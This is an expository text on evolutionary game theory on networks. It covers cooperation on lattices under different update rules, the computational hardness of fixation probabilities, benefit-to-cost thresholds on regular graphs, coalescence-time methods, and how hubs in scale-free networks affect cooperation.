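Just below the temptation at which cooperators die out, Szabó and Tőke saw them living in scattered colonies that moved, merged, split and sometimes vanished. On a small lattice all the colonies can vanish by chance, so a simulation can end with 0% cooperators in a game where they would survive on a large lattice. Szabó and Tőke used lattices with sides of 200 to 1,000, with the larger ones near the thresholds. Perc and colleagues recommend sides of 200 to 1,600 and transients of 10,000 to a million steps.

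Near the transition at K = 0.1, the share of cooperators shrank in proportion to (1.847 − T)^0.56. This fits directed percolation, a family of models that also describes epidemics on the verge of dying out. From that family's known exponents, one can estimate that moving ten times closer to the threshold cuts the share of cooperators to about a quarter, makes the typical spatial pattern about 5 times as wide, and makes the population take about 20 times as long to settle. Keeping the lattice equally large relative to its patterns then takes nearly 600 times as much computing.

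Approximate equations cannot replace simulations here. Szabó and Tőke also used them to calculate the probability of every strategy combination on clusters of up to six neighbouring cells. Away from the thresholds, the results for clusters of four or more cells agreed well with the simulations. Near the extinction of cooperators, the equations wrongly predicted a straight-line decline for clusters of four and six cells and a sudden jump for clusters of five.

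Under Nowak and May's deterministic rule, small groups of defectors can stay in fixed places for ever, so the final share of cooperators depends on the starting pattern. The Fermi rule adds noise, which makes these groups wander, collide and disappear, so the long-run share no longer depends on the start.

### Results that belong to one rule or one game

With eight neighbours and self-play, cooperators survive up to T = 2 under the deterministic rule. Szabó and Tőke kept the lattice and the payoffs but used the Fermi rule, and cooperators died out before T reached 1.4 at each of the three noise levels they tried. They attributed part of the difference to randomness, which breaks up the straight fronts along which cooperators advance.

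Carlos Roca, José Cuesta and Ángel Sánchez tested such differences systematically in *Effect of Spatial Structure on the Evolution of Cooperation* (2009). Earlier studies had each used a particular game, network and update rule, and some of their conclusions contradicted one another. Roca and his co-authors simulated the whole range of two-player, two-move games under several update rules and on several networks. They found that changing the update rule can change the effect of spatial structure, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. A statement such as "lattices promote cooperation" is therefore incomplete unless it names the game and the rule.

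Different games are also hard to compare, because the level of cooperation in each depends on its own costs and benefits. Iyer and Killingback combine the results for all parameter values of a game into a single number, the cooperation index, which they can compare between games. But a network that increases cooperation a lot over a narrow range of values may score the same as one that increases it slightly over the whole range.

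### Calculating instead of simulating

Simulation is useful because calculating the fixation probability exactly is impractical for large networks. In principle, the update rule gives the probability of moving from any arrangement of strategies to any other, so the fixation probability can be found by solving a set of linear equations, one for each arrangement. But with two strategies, a network of N nodes has 2^N arrangements, which is about a million for 20 nodes and more than 10^30 for 100.

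A well-mixed population of N individuals has only N + 1 states, because only the number of cooperators matters. *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Hindersin, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compares the accuracy and running time of the available methods for that case. A star graph is also manageable, because its state is just the hub's strategy and the number of cooperators around it.

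Under weak selection, the condition for selection to favour cooperation depends on coalescence times, one for each pair of nodes, so the number of unknowns grows with N² rather than 2^N. A network of 1,000 nodes still has a million unknowns, which Wang and colleagues report is too many for a personal laptop's memory. The largest population they know of in the literature had about 5,000 nodes, whereas a laptop can easily simulate a 400 × 400 lattice, which has 160,000. The exact method has no sampling error, so it is most useful for measuring tiny shifts in fixation probability, where simulation takes the most computation.

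Probably no fast method can give exact answers for every network and every strength of selection. In *The computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics*, Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak (2016) studied a model with birth-death updating, in which fitness equals the total payoff, or zero if that total is negative. They proved that even deciding whether a newcomer's fixation probability is greater than zero is NP-hard. A fast method for this problem could therefore be used to quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

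Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues start their proof from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula with three terms per clause. They use a game in which newcomers earn 1 from each resident neighbour and lose 1 to each fellow newcomer, while residents earn nothing. Residents never reproduce, and a newcomer can spread only until half its neighbours are newcomers, so it can fill only some of the nodes around it. For any formula, they construct a network on which the choice of nodes to fill corresponds to a choice of true and false values, and on which newcomers can fill every node only if the formula has a solution.

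Calculating the fixation probability is harder still, at least as hard as counting the solutions of such a problem. If players interact on one network and reproduce on another, it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

Simulation does not avoid this difficulty. A single run of the newcomer game is quick, because newcomers are never replaced. If no positive fixation probability were too small, a modest number of runs would detect it and so solve 3-SAT. Some of these probabilities must therefore be so small that a feasible number of runs would usually give an estimate of zero, unless randomized algorithms can solve NP problems efficiently. The proofs concern worst-case networks, so they do not rule out exact results on lattices and other regular graphs, or under weak selection.

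The hardness results depend on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false. The hypothesis held that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the new algorithm takes time 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n), ignoring constants and smaller factors. This grows more slowly than any true exponential but faster than any fixed power of n, so it does not disprove P ≠ NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 2026), Fortnow still described P versus NP as open and expected no proof in his lifetime.

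The results of Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues therefore stand, but the stronger claim that these fixation problems need exponential time because 3-SAT does no longer follows. The new algorithm doesn't make them easier to solve either. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new even for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables, and nobody has shown that the general fixation problem belongs to NP. For 3-SAT itself, the gain is purely theoretical. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

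## How large must the benefit be when everyone has the same number of neighbours?

Regular graphs under weak selection escape the computational hardness that rules out a general solution, and the answer there is short. On a large regular graph of degree k, with death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation in the donation game if

b/c > k.

Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the rule in 2006 that the benefit of helping must exceed its cost multiplied by the number of neighbours. Above this threshold, a lone cooperator's fixation probability is greater than 1/N, where N is the population size, and that of a lone defector among cooperators is less than 1/N. On a lattice with four neighbours, the benefit must be more than four times the cost, and with eight neighbours more than eight times.

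The cycle, a ring on which everyone has two neighbours, is the easiest case because the descendants of one cooperator always form a single unbroken row, which can change only at its ends. If the defector just outside the row dies, the last cooperator in the row, who earns b − 2c, competes for the place with a defector further out, who earns 0. If the last cooperator dies instead, the next cooperator in the row, who earns 2b − 2c, competes with the defector outside, who earns b. In both cases the cooperator earns more exactly when b > 2c. Very short rows behave slightly differently, but this hardly matters in a large population.

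### One more cooperating neighbour

On other graphs, cooperators form clusters of many different shapes, so Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation. This method tracks only the share of cooperators, x, and how often linked individuals have the same strategy. It assumes that a neighbour's strategy depends on the individual it is linked to and on nobody further away. The assumption suits an infinite tree, which has no loops. A large random regular graph is similar because most of its loops are long.

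As before, a cooperator's neighbours cooperate with probability q and a defector's with probability q′. Ignore payoffs for the moment and count linked pairs of cooperators. When a cooperator replaces a dead defector, the parent is a neighbour and certainly cooperates, and each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q′. The population gains 1 + (k − 1)q′ pairs on average. When a defector replaces a dead cooperator, the parent defects, and the population loses (k − 1)q pairs. Without selection the two replacements are equally frequent, so the number of pairs settles when

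(k − 1)(q − q′) = 1.

A cooperator therefore has, on average, exactly one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than a defector has. With k = 4 and half the population cooperating, a cooperator has an average of 2 cooperators among its other three neighbours, and a defector has 1. If only 10% cooperate, the averages are 1.2 and 0.2.

The derivation needs weak selection and a large population so that clustering adjusts to each value of the overall share x long before x has changed much. Copying alone creates the clustering within a few rounds of replacement. Payoffs have little effect on x under weak selection, and luck takes on the order of N rounds to move it very far. The calculation can therefore treat clustering as settled.

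Suppose an individual dies, and a cooperator and a defector compete for the empty place. Both were neighbours of the dead individual and received the same amount from it, so that amount doesn't affect the comparison. Among its other k − 1 neighbours, the cooperator has one more cooperator than the defector does, and so receives an extra b. It loses c for each of its k neighbours, while the defector loses nothing. The cooperator's payoff is higher by b − kc, which gives the rule b/c > k.

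Comparing average payoffs would give a slightly different threshold. The assortment, q − q′, is 1/(k − 1), so cooperators earn more than defectors on average when b/c exceeds k − 1. Selection still works against cooperators when b/c lies between k − 1 and k, because the competition is between neighbours of the same empty node, not between a typical cooperator and a typical defector.

### Small populations and crowded graphs

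Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule with a million runs for each combination of graph and benefit, on populations of 100 and 500 with average degrees from 2 to 10. Cooperators needed b/c to be slightly greater than k, and the gap was larger in the smaller population. They concluded that b/c > k is necessary but not quite sufficient.

For a finite population of N individuals, the exact condition is

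b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

With N = 100 and k = 4, the threshold is 98/23, or about 4.26. Peter Taylor, Troy Day and Geoff Wild found the formula for this threshold in 2007 for graphs with enough symmetry. In *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, Yu-Ting Chen then proved it for every finite connected regular graph and any number of randomly placed cooperators.

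| Neighbours (k) | Threshold for b/c, N = 100 | Threshold for b/c, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 9.33 | 8.01 |
| 20 | 32.7 | 20.1 |
| 40 | 196 | 40.3 |
| 50 | none | 50.5 |

As the number of neighbours grows, the threshold rises slowly at first and then very fast. Once everyone is linked to half the population or more, no benefit is large enough. Assortment is slightly negative in a finite well-mixed population, and the effect that causes this also works against clustering on a graph, cancelling it at k = N/2.

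Starting positions can still matter at that point. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016) gives the example of a graph of eight nodes, each with four neighbours, where selection never favours a single cooperator but can favour cooperation when several cooperators start in certain positions.

Chen's theorem gives the size of the advantage as well as the threshold, and the advantage is small. For N = 100, k = 4 and c = 1, with payoffs added up and a selection strength of 0.001, a lone cooperator takes over with a probability of about 0.0094 if b = 3 and 0.0108 if b = 6, compared with 0.0100 under neutral drift. Even at b = 6, which is above the threshold, a lone cooperator disappears almost 99% of the time.

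### Counting relatives

Pair approximation ignores triangles, which are common in most social networks. Allen and Nowak's exact proof for graphs that look the same from every node shows why this does not matter here. The proof uses a notion of relatedness from genetics, in which two individuals are identical by descent if no mutation separates either of them from their common ancestor. Let rₙ be the probability that an individual is identical by descent to the individual at the end of an n-step random walk starting from it. Without selection and with rare mutation, rₙ − rₙ₊₁ is proportional to Npₙ − 1, where pₙ is the probability that the walk ends where it began.

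Under death-birth updating, an individual competes with others two steps away, because two neighbours of an empty node are two steps apart. When a cooperator helps a neighbour, the neighbour gains at the expense of individuals two steps further on, who are three steps from the cooperator. When the cooperator pays the cost, individuals two steps away gain. Selection therefore favours cooperation if

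b(r₁ − r₃) > c(r₀ − r₂).

A random walk is back where it started with probability 1 after zero steps, 0 after one step and 1/k after two steps. Substituting these values into the condition gives b(N/k − 2) > c(N − 2), the finite-population formula.

A triangle lets a walk return in three steps, so it first affects p₃, which does not appear in the condition. Under weak selection, the four-neighbour square lattice and the kagome lattice therefore have the same threshold if they have the same number of nodes. Wang and colleagues note, however, that clustering does affect the exact threshold for public goods games. In *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016) found that pair approximation for group games matched simulations on cycles and random regular graphs but erred systematically on some other graphs.

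Inclusive fitness theory, which W. D. Hamilton founded in the 1960s to explain why animals help their kin, weighs benefits and costs by relatedness. Under Hamilton's rule, helping spreads if rb > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient. Taylor, Day and Wild used this approach in 2007, and Peña and colleagues express the result as a "scaled relatedness" of (N − 2k)/(k(N − 2)), which already accounts for competition among relatives. For N = 100 and k = 4, it is 0.235 and its inverse is 4.26. In a very large population it is 1/k. The players need not be family, because copying along links makes neighbours share a strategy by descent, and they share one more often when people have fewer neighbours.

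The same method handles links of unequal strength. Suppose everyone spends 70% of their interactions with one neighbour and 10% with each of three others, on a graph that looks the same from every node. A two-step random walk then returns to its start with probability 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, so each person has in effect 1/0.52, or 1.9, neighbours, and the threshold in a large population falls from 4 to 1.9. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extends this "effective degree" to any network in which every node's links have the same total weight. Other networks need a more general formula.

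### Why birth-death updating gives cooperators nothing

Ohtsuki and colleagues found that under birth-death updating, selection never favours cooperation in the donation game, whatever the benefit, even though cooperators still cluster. *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* shows that under weak selection the local arrangement of strategies settles into the same balance under both rules, so a cooperator still has one extra cooperator among its other neighbours.

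The difference arises because birth-death updating makes linked individuals compete directly. When a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, either can reproduce and replace the other. Among their other neighbours, the cooperator has one more cooperator than the defector does, which is worth b. But the defector also receives b from the cooperator it is linked to, so these benefits cancel and the cooperator's payoff is lower by kc. Pairwise comparison gives the same result because it also compares the payoffs of two linked individuals.

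Relatedness explains more fully why birth-death updating never favours helping. A recipient of help reproduces more, and its extra offspring replace its neighbours. Because each individual is a copy of one of its neighbours, the donor is on average very slightly more closely related to the recipient's neighbours than to the recipient. Help therefore only moves reproductive success from some relatives to others. The exact condition for helping to be favoured becomes −b > c(N − 1), which no positive b can satisfy.

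Many accounts explain the cancellation by saying that people cooperate and compete with the same neighbours. Allen and Nowak consider this incomplete, because birth-death updating gives cooperators no advantage even when people play on one graph and learn on another. The copying argument covers that case too, because the recipient's strategy came from the neighbours its offspring would displace, wherever the recipient lives.

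The order of birth and death is not decisive either. Payoff can affect survival instead of reproduction, and that reverses the results:

| Update rule | Payoff affects | Threshold on a large graph | Threshold for N = 100, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | reproduction | k | 4.26 |
| Birth-death | survival | k | 4.26 |
| Imitation | being copied or keeping one's strategy | k + 2 | 6.56 |
| Birth-death | reproduction | none | none |
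| Death-birth | survival | none | none |
| Pairwise comparison | copying | none | none |

Cooperators benefit when the competitors are two steps apart but gain nothing when they are direct neighbours. Imitation lies in between because an individual can keep its own strategy, so it competes with its neighbours while they compete with one another. Its higher threshold makes sense because defectors on the edge of a cluster earn well and are slow to change.

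Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, found it troubling that the condition for cooperation depends on the order of birth and death, because real populations do not follow a strict sequence of one birth and one death. They let each step follow one rule or the other at random. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Mixed updating in structured populations* that if a share s of the steps are death-birth, the condition on a regular graph becomes b/c > k/s. With four neighbours, the threshold is 8 for an even mixture and 40 if only one step in ten is death-birth. Reassuringly, the support for cooperation declines gradually and vanishes only under pure birth-death updating. But applying the rule to a real population requires knowing s, which is probably harder to measure than k.

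### Other games

Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, extended the theory from the donation game to any game with two players and two strategies. Under weak selection, cooperators are more common than defectors in the long run if

σR + S > T + σP.

The structure coefficient σ depends on the network, the update rule, the population size and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. The proof starts from weak selection, under which payoffs have only a linear effect, so the condition for one strategy to be favoured over the other must be a weighted sum of the four payoffs. Swapping the names of the two strategies cannot change the outcome, so R and P must have weights of equal size and opposite sign, as must S and T. The coefficient σ is the ratio of these two sizes.

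A large well-mixed population has σ = 1. On a large regular graph with death-birth updating,

σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1),

which is 3 on a cycle, 1.67 with four neighbours and 1.29 with eight. Since σ is above 1, the payoffs between players with the same strategy count for more than those between players with different strategies. Under birth-death updating σ is (N − 2)/N on many regular graphs, the same as in a well-mixed population.

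Take a game with T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0. The condition is 7σ > 10, which gives a critical degree k of 17/3, or about 5.67. Cooperators should outnumber defectors when everyone has five or fewer neighbours and be outnumbered when everyone has six or more. For finite populations, Tarnita and colleagues give σ = ((k + 1)N − 4k)/((k − 1)N), so with five neighbours the population must also have more than 70 members.

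Whether cooperators outnumber defectors is a different question from whether they do better than chance, although both have the same threshold in the donation game. In the game considered here, the general conditions derived by Ohtsuki and colleagues imply that a lone cooperator among defectors has a greater than 1/N chance of taking over, which is the chance it would have by luck alone, when each individual has at most seven neighbours. The same is true of a lone defector among cooperators when each individual has at least five, so with five, six or seven neighbours selection favours whichever strategy is rare.

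In the stag hunt from the earlier table, with R = 3, S = −3, T = 2 and P = 0, rowing wins only if σ > 5/3. It therefore wins with three neighbours, ties with four and loses in a well-mixed population. A σ above 1 also helps cooperators in the snowdrift game, because mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection. Cooperation was often lower on lattices in simulations of that game, but they used other update rules and stronger selection.

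Degree can matter under birth-death updating too, in games other than the donation game. In *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, Dubey and Chakraborty (2026) call an established strategy stable if newcomers are less fit and are less likely to take over than they would be by luck alone. Suppose that two conventions compete, and that a pair earns 4 each if both follow the new one and 2 each if both follow the old one. In a mixed pair, the follower of the new convention earns 0 and the other earns 1. By their formula, a lone follower of the new convention in a large population is more likely to take over than by luck alone when everyone has three or four neighbours, and less likely when everyone has six or more.

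For two strategies, this repeats what Ohtsuki and colleagues found for birth-death updating. The new result is a formula for three strategies, with two kinds of newcomer present at once. When three conventions compete, all three are stable in an infinite well-mixed population, but below a critical degree only the one with the highest payoff when everyone follows it remains stable. The formula also gives a lone cooperator in the donation game a fixation probability below 1/N at every degree, as expected. The plotted results cover populations of 11 to 200 with degrees up to N − 1, but the derivation uses pair approximation, which is reliable only when N is much larger than the degree k, so the critical degrees are more reliable for sparse networks than for dense ones.

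### Stronger selection and mutation

Exact results for stronger selection exist only for very simple graphs, such as the cycle. Allen and Nowak report that on a large cycle with death-birth updating, if fitness equals payoff, selection favours cooperation when R(R + S) > P(P + T). Under weak selection the condition is 3R + S > T + 3P. Both conditions hold for T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. If P rises to 1.4, weak selection opposes cooperation (9 < 9.2), but strong selection still favours it (9 > 8.96). The two thresholds are close here but may not be on other graphs.

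The difference is larger for pairwise comparison, which never favours cooperation on a regular graph under weak selection. Yet in the simulations of Hauert and Szabó, cooperators survived on a square lattice under this kind of rule when the benefit was large enough. The two results are compatible because random copying alone determines how strategies cluster in the weak-selection limit, whereas strong selection also reshapes the clusters, removing exposed cooperators and keeping well-protected ones. Under strong selection, details of the network other than its degree therefore matter too, and *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that overlapping triangles can give cooperation an additional boost.

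Mutation, or players trying strategies at random, hurts cooperators by breaking up their clusters. On a cycle of five players without mutation, the threshold for b/c is 6. When Tarnita and colleagues simulated the same cycle with one offspring in five adopting a random strategy, σ fell from 1.4 to 1.271, which raises the threshold to about 8.4.

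## What changes when some individuals have many more neighbours than others?

On a regular graph nobody can earn more than others simply by having more partners. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco removed that restriction by simulating the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game on scale-free networks, which have a few large hubs. Cooperators came to dominate across the whole range of payoffs tested, up to a temptation of T = 2. A 2006 paper with Tom Lenaerts extended the finding to the stag hunt.

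In these simulations, each player plays all its neighbours in every generation and adds up its payoffs. It then compares its total with that of one random neighbour. If the neighbour earned more, the player copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference, as in Fu and colleagues' lattice model. The prisoner's dilemma uses Nowak and May's payoffs, R = 1 and P = S = 0, so a player earns only from neighbours who cooperate.

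### How a hub keeps cooperation and loses defection

When T = 1.5, a hub with 50 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, earns 25 if it cooperates and 37.5 if it defects. A player with four neighbours can earn at most 6, by defecting against four cooperators. So whichever strategy the hub follows, its neighbours with few connections will tend to copy it, and it will not copy them.

If the hub cooperates, its neighbours start to cooperate too and its payoff rises. With 45 cooperating neighbours it earns 45, which widens its lead over any defector with few links. Only another hub can now earn enough to change the first hub's strategy.

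At first, a hub earns more by defecting, and its neighbours are more likely to copy it. A neighbour who earns 3 and compares itself with a defecting hub copies it with probability (37.5 − 3)/75 = 0.46, against 0.29 if the hub cooperates. The denominator is the larger of the two players' degrees, 50, times the largest possible payoff difference in one game, 1.5. But each cooperating neighbour that copies the defecting hub lowers the hub's payoff by 1.5 per generation. Once only two of the 50 neighbours still cooperate, the hub earns 3, no more than many ordinary players. If it then compares itself with a cooperating hub of the same size that earns 45, it switches to cooperation with probability 0.56.

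That last step matters because hubs in networks built by Barabási and Albert's method tend to be linked to one another, and cooperating hubs can support each other much as neighbouring cooperators do on a lattice. Scale-free networks with randomly placed links and Erdős–Rényi random graphs also raise cooperation, but by less.

### What if links cost something?

A hub wins these comparisons mostly because it plays more games. With P = S = 0, an extra link can raise a player's total payoff but never lower it. Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, asked what happens if each game also subtracts a fixed amount h from both players' payoffs, for instance to represent the effort of keeping up the contact.

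This cost doesn't change the dilemma, since it lowers all four payoffs equally. It doesn't change the outcome on a regular graph either, because every player has the same total cost. On an uneven network, it can reverse the ranking of players by payoff. The cooperating hub with 25 cooperating neighbours out of 50 now earns 25 − 50h, and a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours out of four earns 2 − 4h. At h = 0.3, the hub earns 10 and the other cooperator earns 0.8. At h = 0.6, they earn −5 and −0.4, so the players with the fewest links look the most successful.

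Masuda compared scale-free networks with random regular graphs, both with 5,000 players and an average of eight neighbours, starting from half cooperators:

| Cost per game (h) | Temptations at which the scale-free network had more cooperators |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | T from 1 to 1.4 |
| 0.6 | T from 1 to 1.1 |
| 1 | none |

Below h = 0.24, well-connected players earned more and rarely changed their strategy, while the others followed them. Above that value, the hubs kept changing strategy instead. When h reached 2 or more, players with few links lost so little compared with everyone else that they kept their original strategies for more than 300,000 generations. The share of cooperators after 5,000 generations was still about one half, but this only reflects the starting mixture, even though it looks like support for cooperation. In the snowdrift game, the scale-free network lost its advantage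 at around h = 1, though cooperation fell less than in the prisoner's dilemma.

The result exposes an easily overlooked assumption in the standard payoffs. Setting P = 0 is harmless in a well-mixed population, where adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing, but on a scale-free network it matters what value a bad encounter is assumed to have.

Averaging payoffs over links goes further, because a hub then scores between 0 and T per game like everyone else. The cooperating hub with half its neighbours cooperating gets 0.5, while a defector with three cooperating neighbours out of four gets 1.125. A cost per link no longer matters because it lowers every average by the same h. Adding payoffs suits someone whose fifty contacts bring fifty separate gains, while averaging suits someone who has to divide a fixed amount of time among them.

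### Tracing two strategies back to a common source

For a long time, nobody could say exactly which uneven networks favour cooperation, even under weak selection. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) solved this problem for death-birth updating with averaged payoffs in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*. Their method works for any connected network, including those with links of unequal strength.

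The method traces strategies backwards in time. Under death-birth updating, each individual got their strategy from a neighbour, who got it from one of their own neighbours, and so on. Without selection, each line of descent is therefore a random walk over the network. If two such walks, one starting from individual i and one from individual j, meet at a node, the two individuals have a common ancestor, so they share a strategy.

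The coalescence time τᵢⱼ is the expected number of steps until the walks meet, if at each step one of the two, picked at random, moves to a random neighbour. For i = j it is zero. For any other pair,

τᵢⱼ = 1 + ½ Σₖ (pᵢₖ τₖⱼ + pⱼₖ τᵢₖ),

where pᵢₖ is the probability that a walker on node i steps to node k. The 1 counts the step about to happen, and the sum averages over where it may lead. Writing this down for every pair gives a set of linear equations with exactly one solution. Coalescence times have a forward meaning too. If one cooperator appears on a random node, τᵢⱼ measures how long i and j will hold different strategies, on average, before one strategy takes over.

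Now let tₙ be the mean coalescence time between the two ends of an n-step random walk, with the starting node chosen in proportion to its degree. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator competes with individuals two steps away. It pays c all the time, and such a competitor pays c too, except while the two differ, so the cooperator's extra cost is proportional to c·t₂. The cooperator's neighbours help it except while they differ from it, which lasts t₁. The competitor's neighbours are three steps from the cooperator, and they differ from it for longer if t₃ is larger than t₁. Selection favours cooperation if the difference in help outweighs the difference in cost:

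b(t₃ − t₁) > c·t₂.

This is another form of the relatedness condition for regular graphs, b(r₁ − r₃) > c(r₀ − r₂), because when mutation is rare, rₙ falls short of 1 by an amount proportional to tₙ. The new part is that the times tₙ can be found on any network.

Four people in a row, 1–2–3–4, are enough to see it work. By symmetry there are only four different times:

| Pair | Equation | Solution |
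|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (also 3 and 4) | τ₁₂ = 1 + τ₁₃/4 | 15/7 |
| 2 and 3 | τ₂₃ = 1 + τ₁₃/2 | 23/7 |
| 1 and 3 (also 2 and 4) | τ₁₃ = 1 + τ₂₃/2 + τ₁₂/4 + τ₁₄/4 | 32/7 |
| 1 and 4 | τ₁₄ = 1 + τ₁₃ | 39/7 |

The average over the three links is t₁ = (15/7 + 23/7 + 15/7)/3 = 53/21. Averaging over walks of two and three steps gives t₂ = 32/21 and t₃ = 61/21. The threshold for b/c is then t₂/(t₃ − t₁) = 32/8 = 4. Of the six connected networks of four people with equal links, this row is the only one where a large enough benefit favours cooperation.

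The triangle with a tail of two from the earlier worked example has a b/c threshold just over 10. A single death-birth step on that network shifted the odds towards the cooperators at b/c = 3, but they already occupied the whole triangle. The threshold concerns a lone cooperator that starts on a random node and has to get through the early stages without cooperating neighbours.

The formula is exact only for weak selection. In simulations on four kinds of uneven network with 100 nodes, Allen and colleagues found that it still predicted the threshold accurately when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%. A cooperative behaviour in yeast has been found to reduce fitness by about the same amount.

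### Stars, and stars joined together

On a star, a walker alternates between the hub and a leaf, so after one or three steps it is on the other kind of node from where it started. The coalescence time between the hub and a leaf is the same for every leaf, so t₁ = t₃. With nine leaves, both are 2.6 and t₂ is 1.6. The condition becomes 0 > 1.6c, and no benefit is large enough to satisfy it. The same is true of stars with links of unequal strength, and of any network made up of two groups in which everyone is linked to all of the other group and none of their own.

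When a leaf dies, the hub fills its place without competition, so payoffs matter only when the hub dies and the leaves compete to replace it. All the leaves receive the same benefit from the hub, their only neighbour, but a cooperating leaf's payoff is lower by c. Defecting leaves therefore have the advantage at any strength of selection. Summing payoffs instead of averaging them doesn't change this, because each leaf has only one link and the hub's payoff never enters a competition.

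This is a result about games between pairs. Wang and Su (2024) found that stars can support cooperation in public goods games.

Joining two stars by a link between their hubs makes cooperation possible. With n leaves on each star, the exact threshold that Allen and colleagues give is

b/c > (n + 1)²(10n² + 17n + 5) / [n(4n³ + 12n² + 11n + 5)].

For n = 1 the network is the row of four people, and the formula correctly gives 4. The threshold falls to 3.32 with two leaves per star, 2.67 with ten and 2.52 with a hundred, and approaches 5/2 as n grows. In that limit t₁ = 6, t₂ = 5 and t₃ = 8, so t₂/(t₃ − t₁) = 5/2. The time t₃ is larger than t₁ because a three-step walk is more likely than a one-step walk to have crossed the bridge, and tracing two people on opposite sides back to a common ancestor takes a very long time.

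Defectors still have the advantage within each star, but cooperators have it between stars. Suppose one star is all cooperators and the other all defectors. If the defecting hub dies, its leaves, which have earned nothing, compete for the place with the cooperating hub across the bridge, which has earned nearly b − c. If the cooperating hub dies, its leaves, which have earned b − c, compete with the defecting hub, which has earned almost nothing. A cooperating star is therefore more likely than a defecting one to take over the other hub and to keep its own hub.

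Joining two stars leaf to leaf gives a limit of 14/5 (the caption of the paper's figure has 3, which is the value for joining a leaf to a hub). Linking the leaves of a single star in pairs, like the blades of a ceiling fan, gives 8 when there are many leaves, but cooperation remains impossible with fewer than six leaves. If the hubs of several stars are all linked to each other, the limit is 2 for three stars, 1.61 for ten and 3/2 for very many. This last value is below the average number of neighbours, which is 2, so cooperation can succeed at a lower b/c than the rule b/c > k requires when k is the average. Wang and colleagues mention later work by Fotouhi and others in which joining uncooperative networks promoted cooperation more generally.

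### Most uneven networks are less favourable

Star clusters are unusual. Allen and colleagues calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 nodes, generated by ten methods, including Barabási and Albert's. On 71% of them, selection could favour cooperation if the benefit was large enough, and the threshold on all of these was higher than the average degree. On the rest the threshold was negative. Selection cannot favour cooperation on these networks, however large the benefit, but it can favour spite, which means harming a neighbour at a cost to oneself.

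The average degree of a random person's random neighbour is a better guide to the threshold than the average degree of the network. It is the higher of the two on uneven networks because hubs are neighbours of so many people. On a star with nine leaves, the average is 1.8 neighbours for a random person and 8.2 for that person's random neighbour. This is still only a rough guide, because changing who is linked to whom can change the threshold even if everyone keeps the same number of neighbours.

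Unequal group sizes also hinder cooperation. Suppose ten people form two groups, with everyone linked inside each group and only very weak links between the groups. The exact formula for this case gives a threshold of 16 if the groups have five members each and 27.6 if they have six and four. With seven and three, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

A strong tie to one particular partner helps cooperation most. If everyone has one partner with whom they interact w times as often as with anyone else, the threshold falls towards 1 as w grows, whatever the rest of the network looks like. The useful quantity is the probability that a neighbour you pick would pick you in return. This probability is low for a person whose main contact is a hub with 50 neighbours.

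Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, applied the same reasoning to scale-free networks. With equal links, death-birth updating and averaged payoffs, uneven networks have higher thresholds for cooperation than regular ones of the same average degree. The paper then made each link's strength inversely proportional to the product of the degrees at its two ends. Someone with two neighbours, one of whom has two neighbours and the other 50, would spend 96% of their interactions with the first. This weighting lowered the thresholds of uneven networks below those of regular ones. It works by reducing the influence of hubs, so it is little evidence that hubs themselves favour cooperation.

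### Reconciling the simulations with the theory

Under weak selection, hubs mostly hinder cooperators, whereas Santos and Pacheco found that hubs help them dominate. Their game with P = S = 0 can be compared with the theory because the condition σR + S > T + σP reduces to T < σ. On a large regular graph with eight neighbours, cooperation is therefore favoured only if T is below 1.29, and the limit is lower on a typical scale-free network with the same average degree. Santos and Pacheco's cooperators did well up to T = 2.

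Both results are right for their own models. Much of the gap comes from how players count payoffs and from which payoffs they compare, as the star shows. These are the conditions under weak selection for a star with many leaves:

| Update rule | Payoffs added up | Payoffs averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | never | never |
| Pairwise comparison | b/c > 3 | never |

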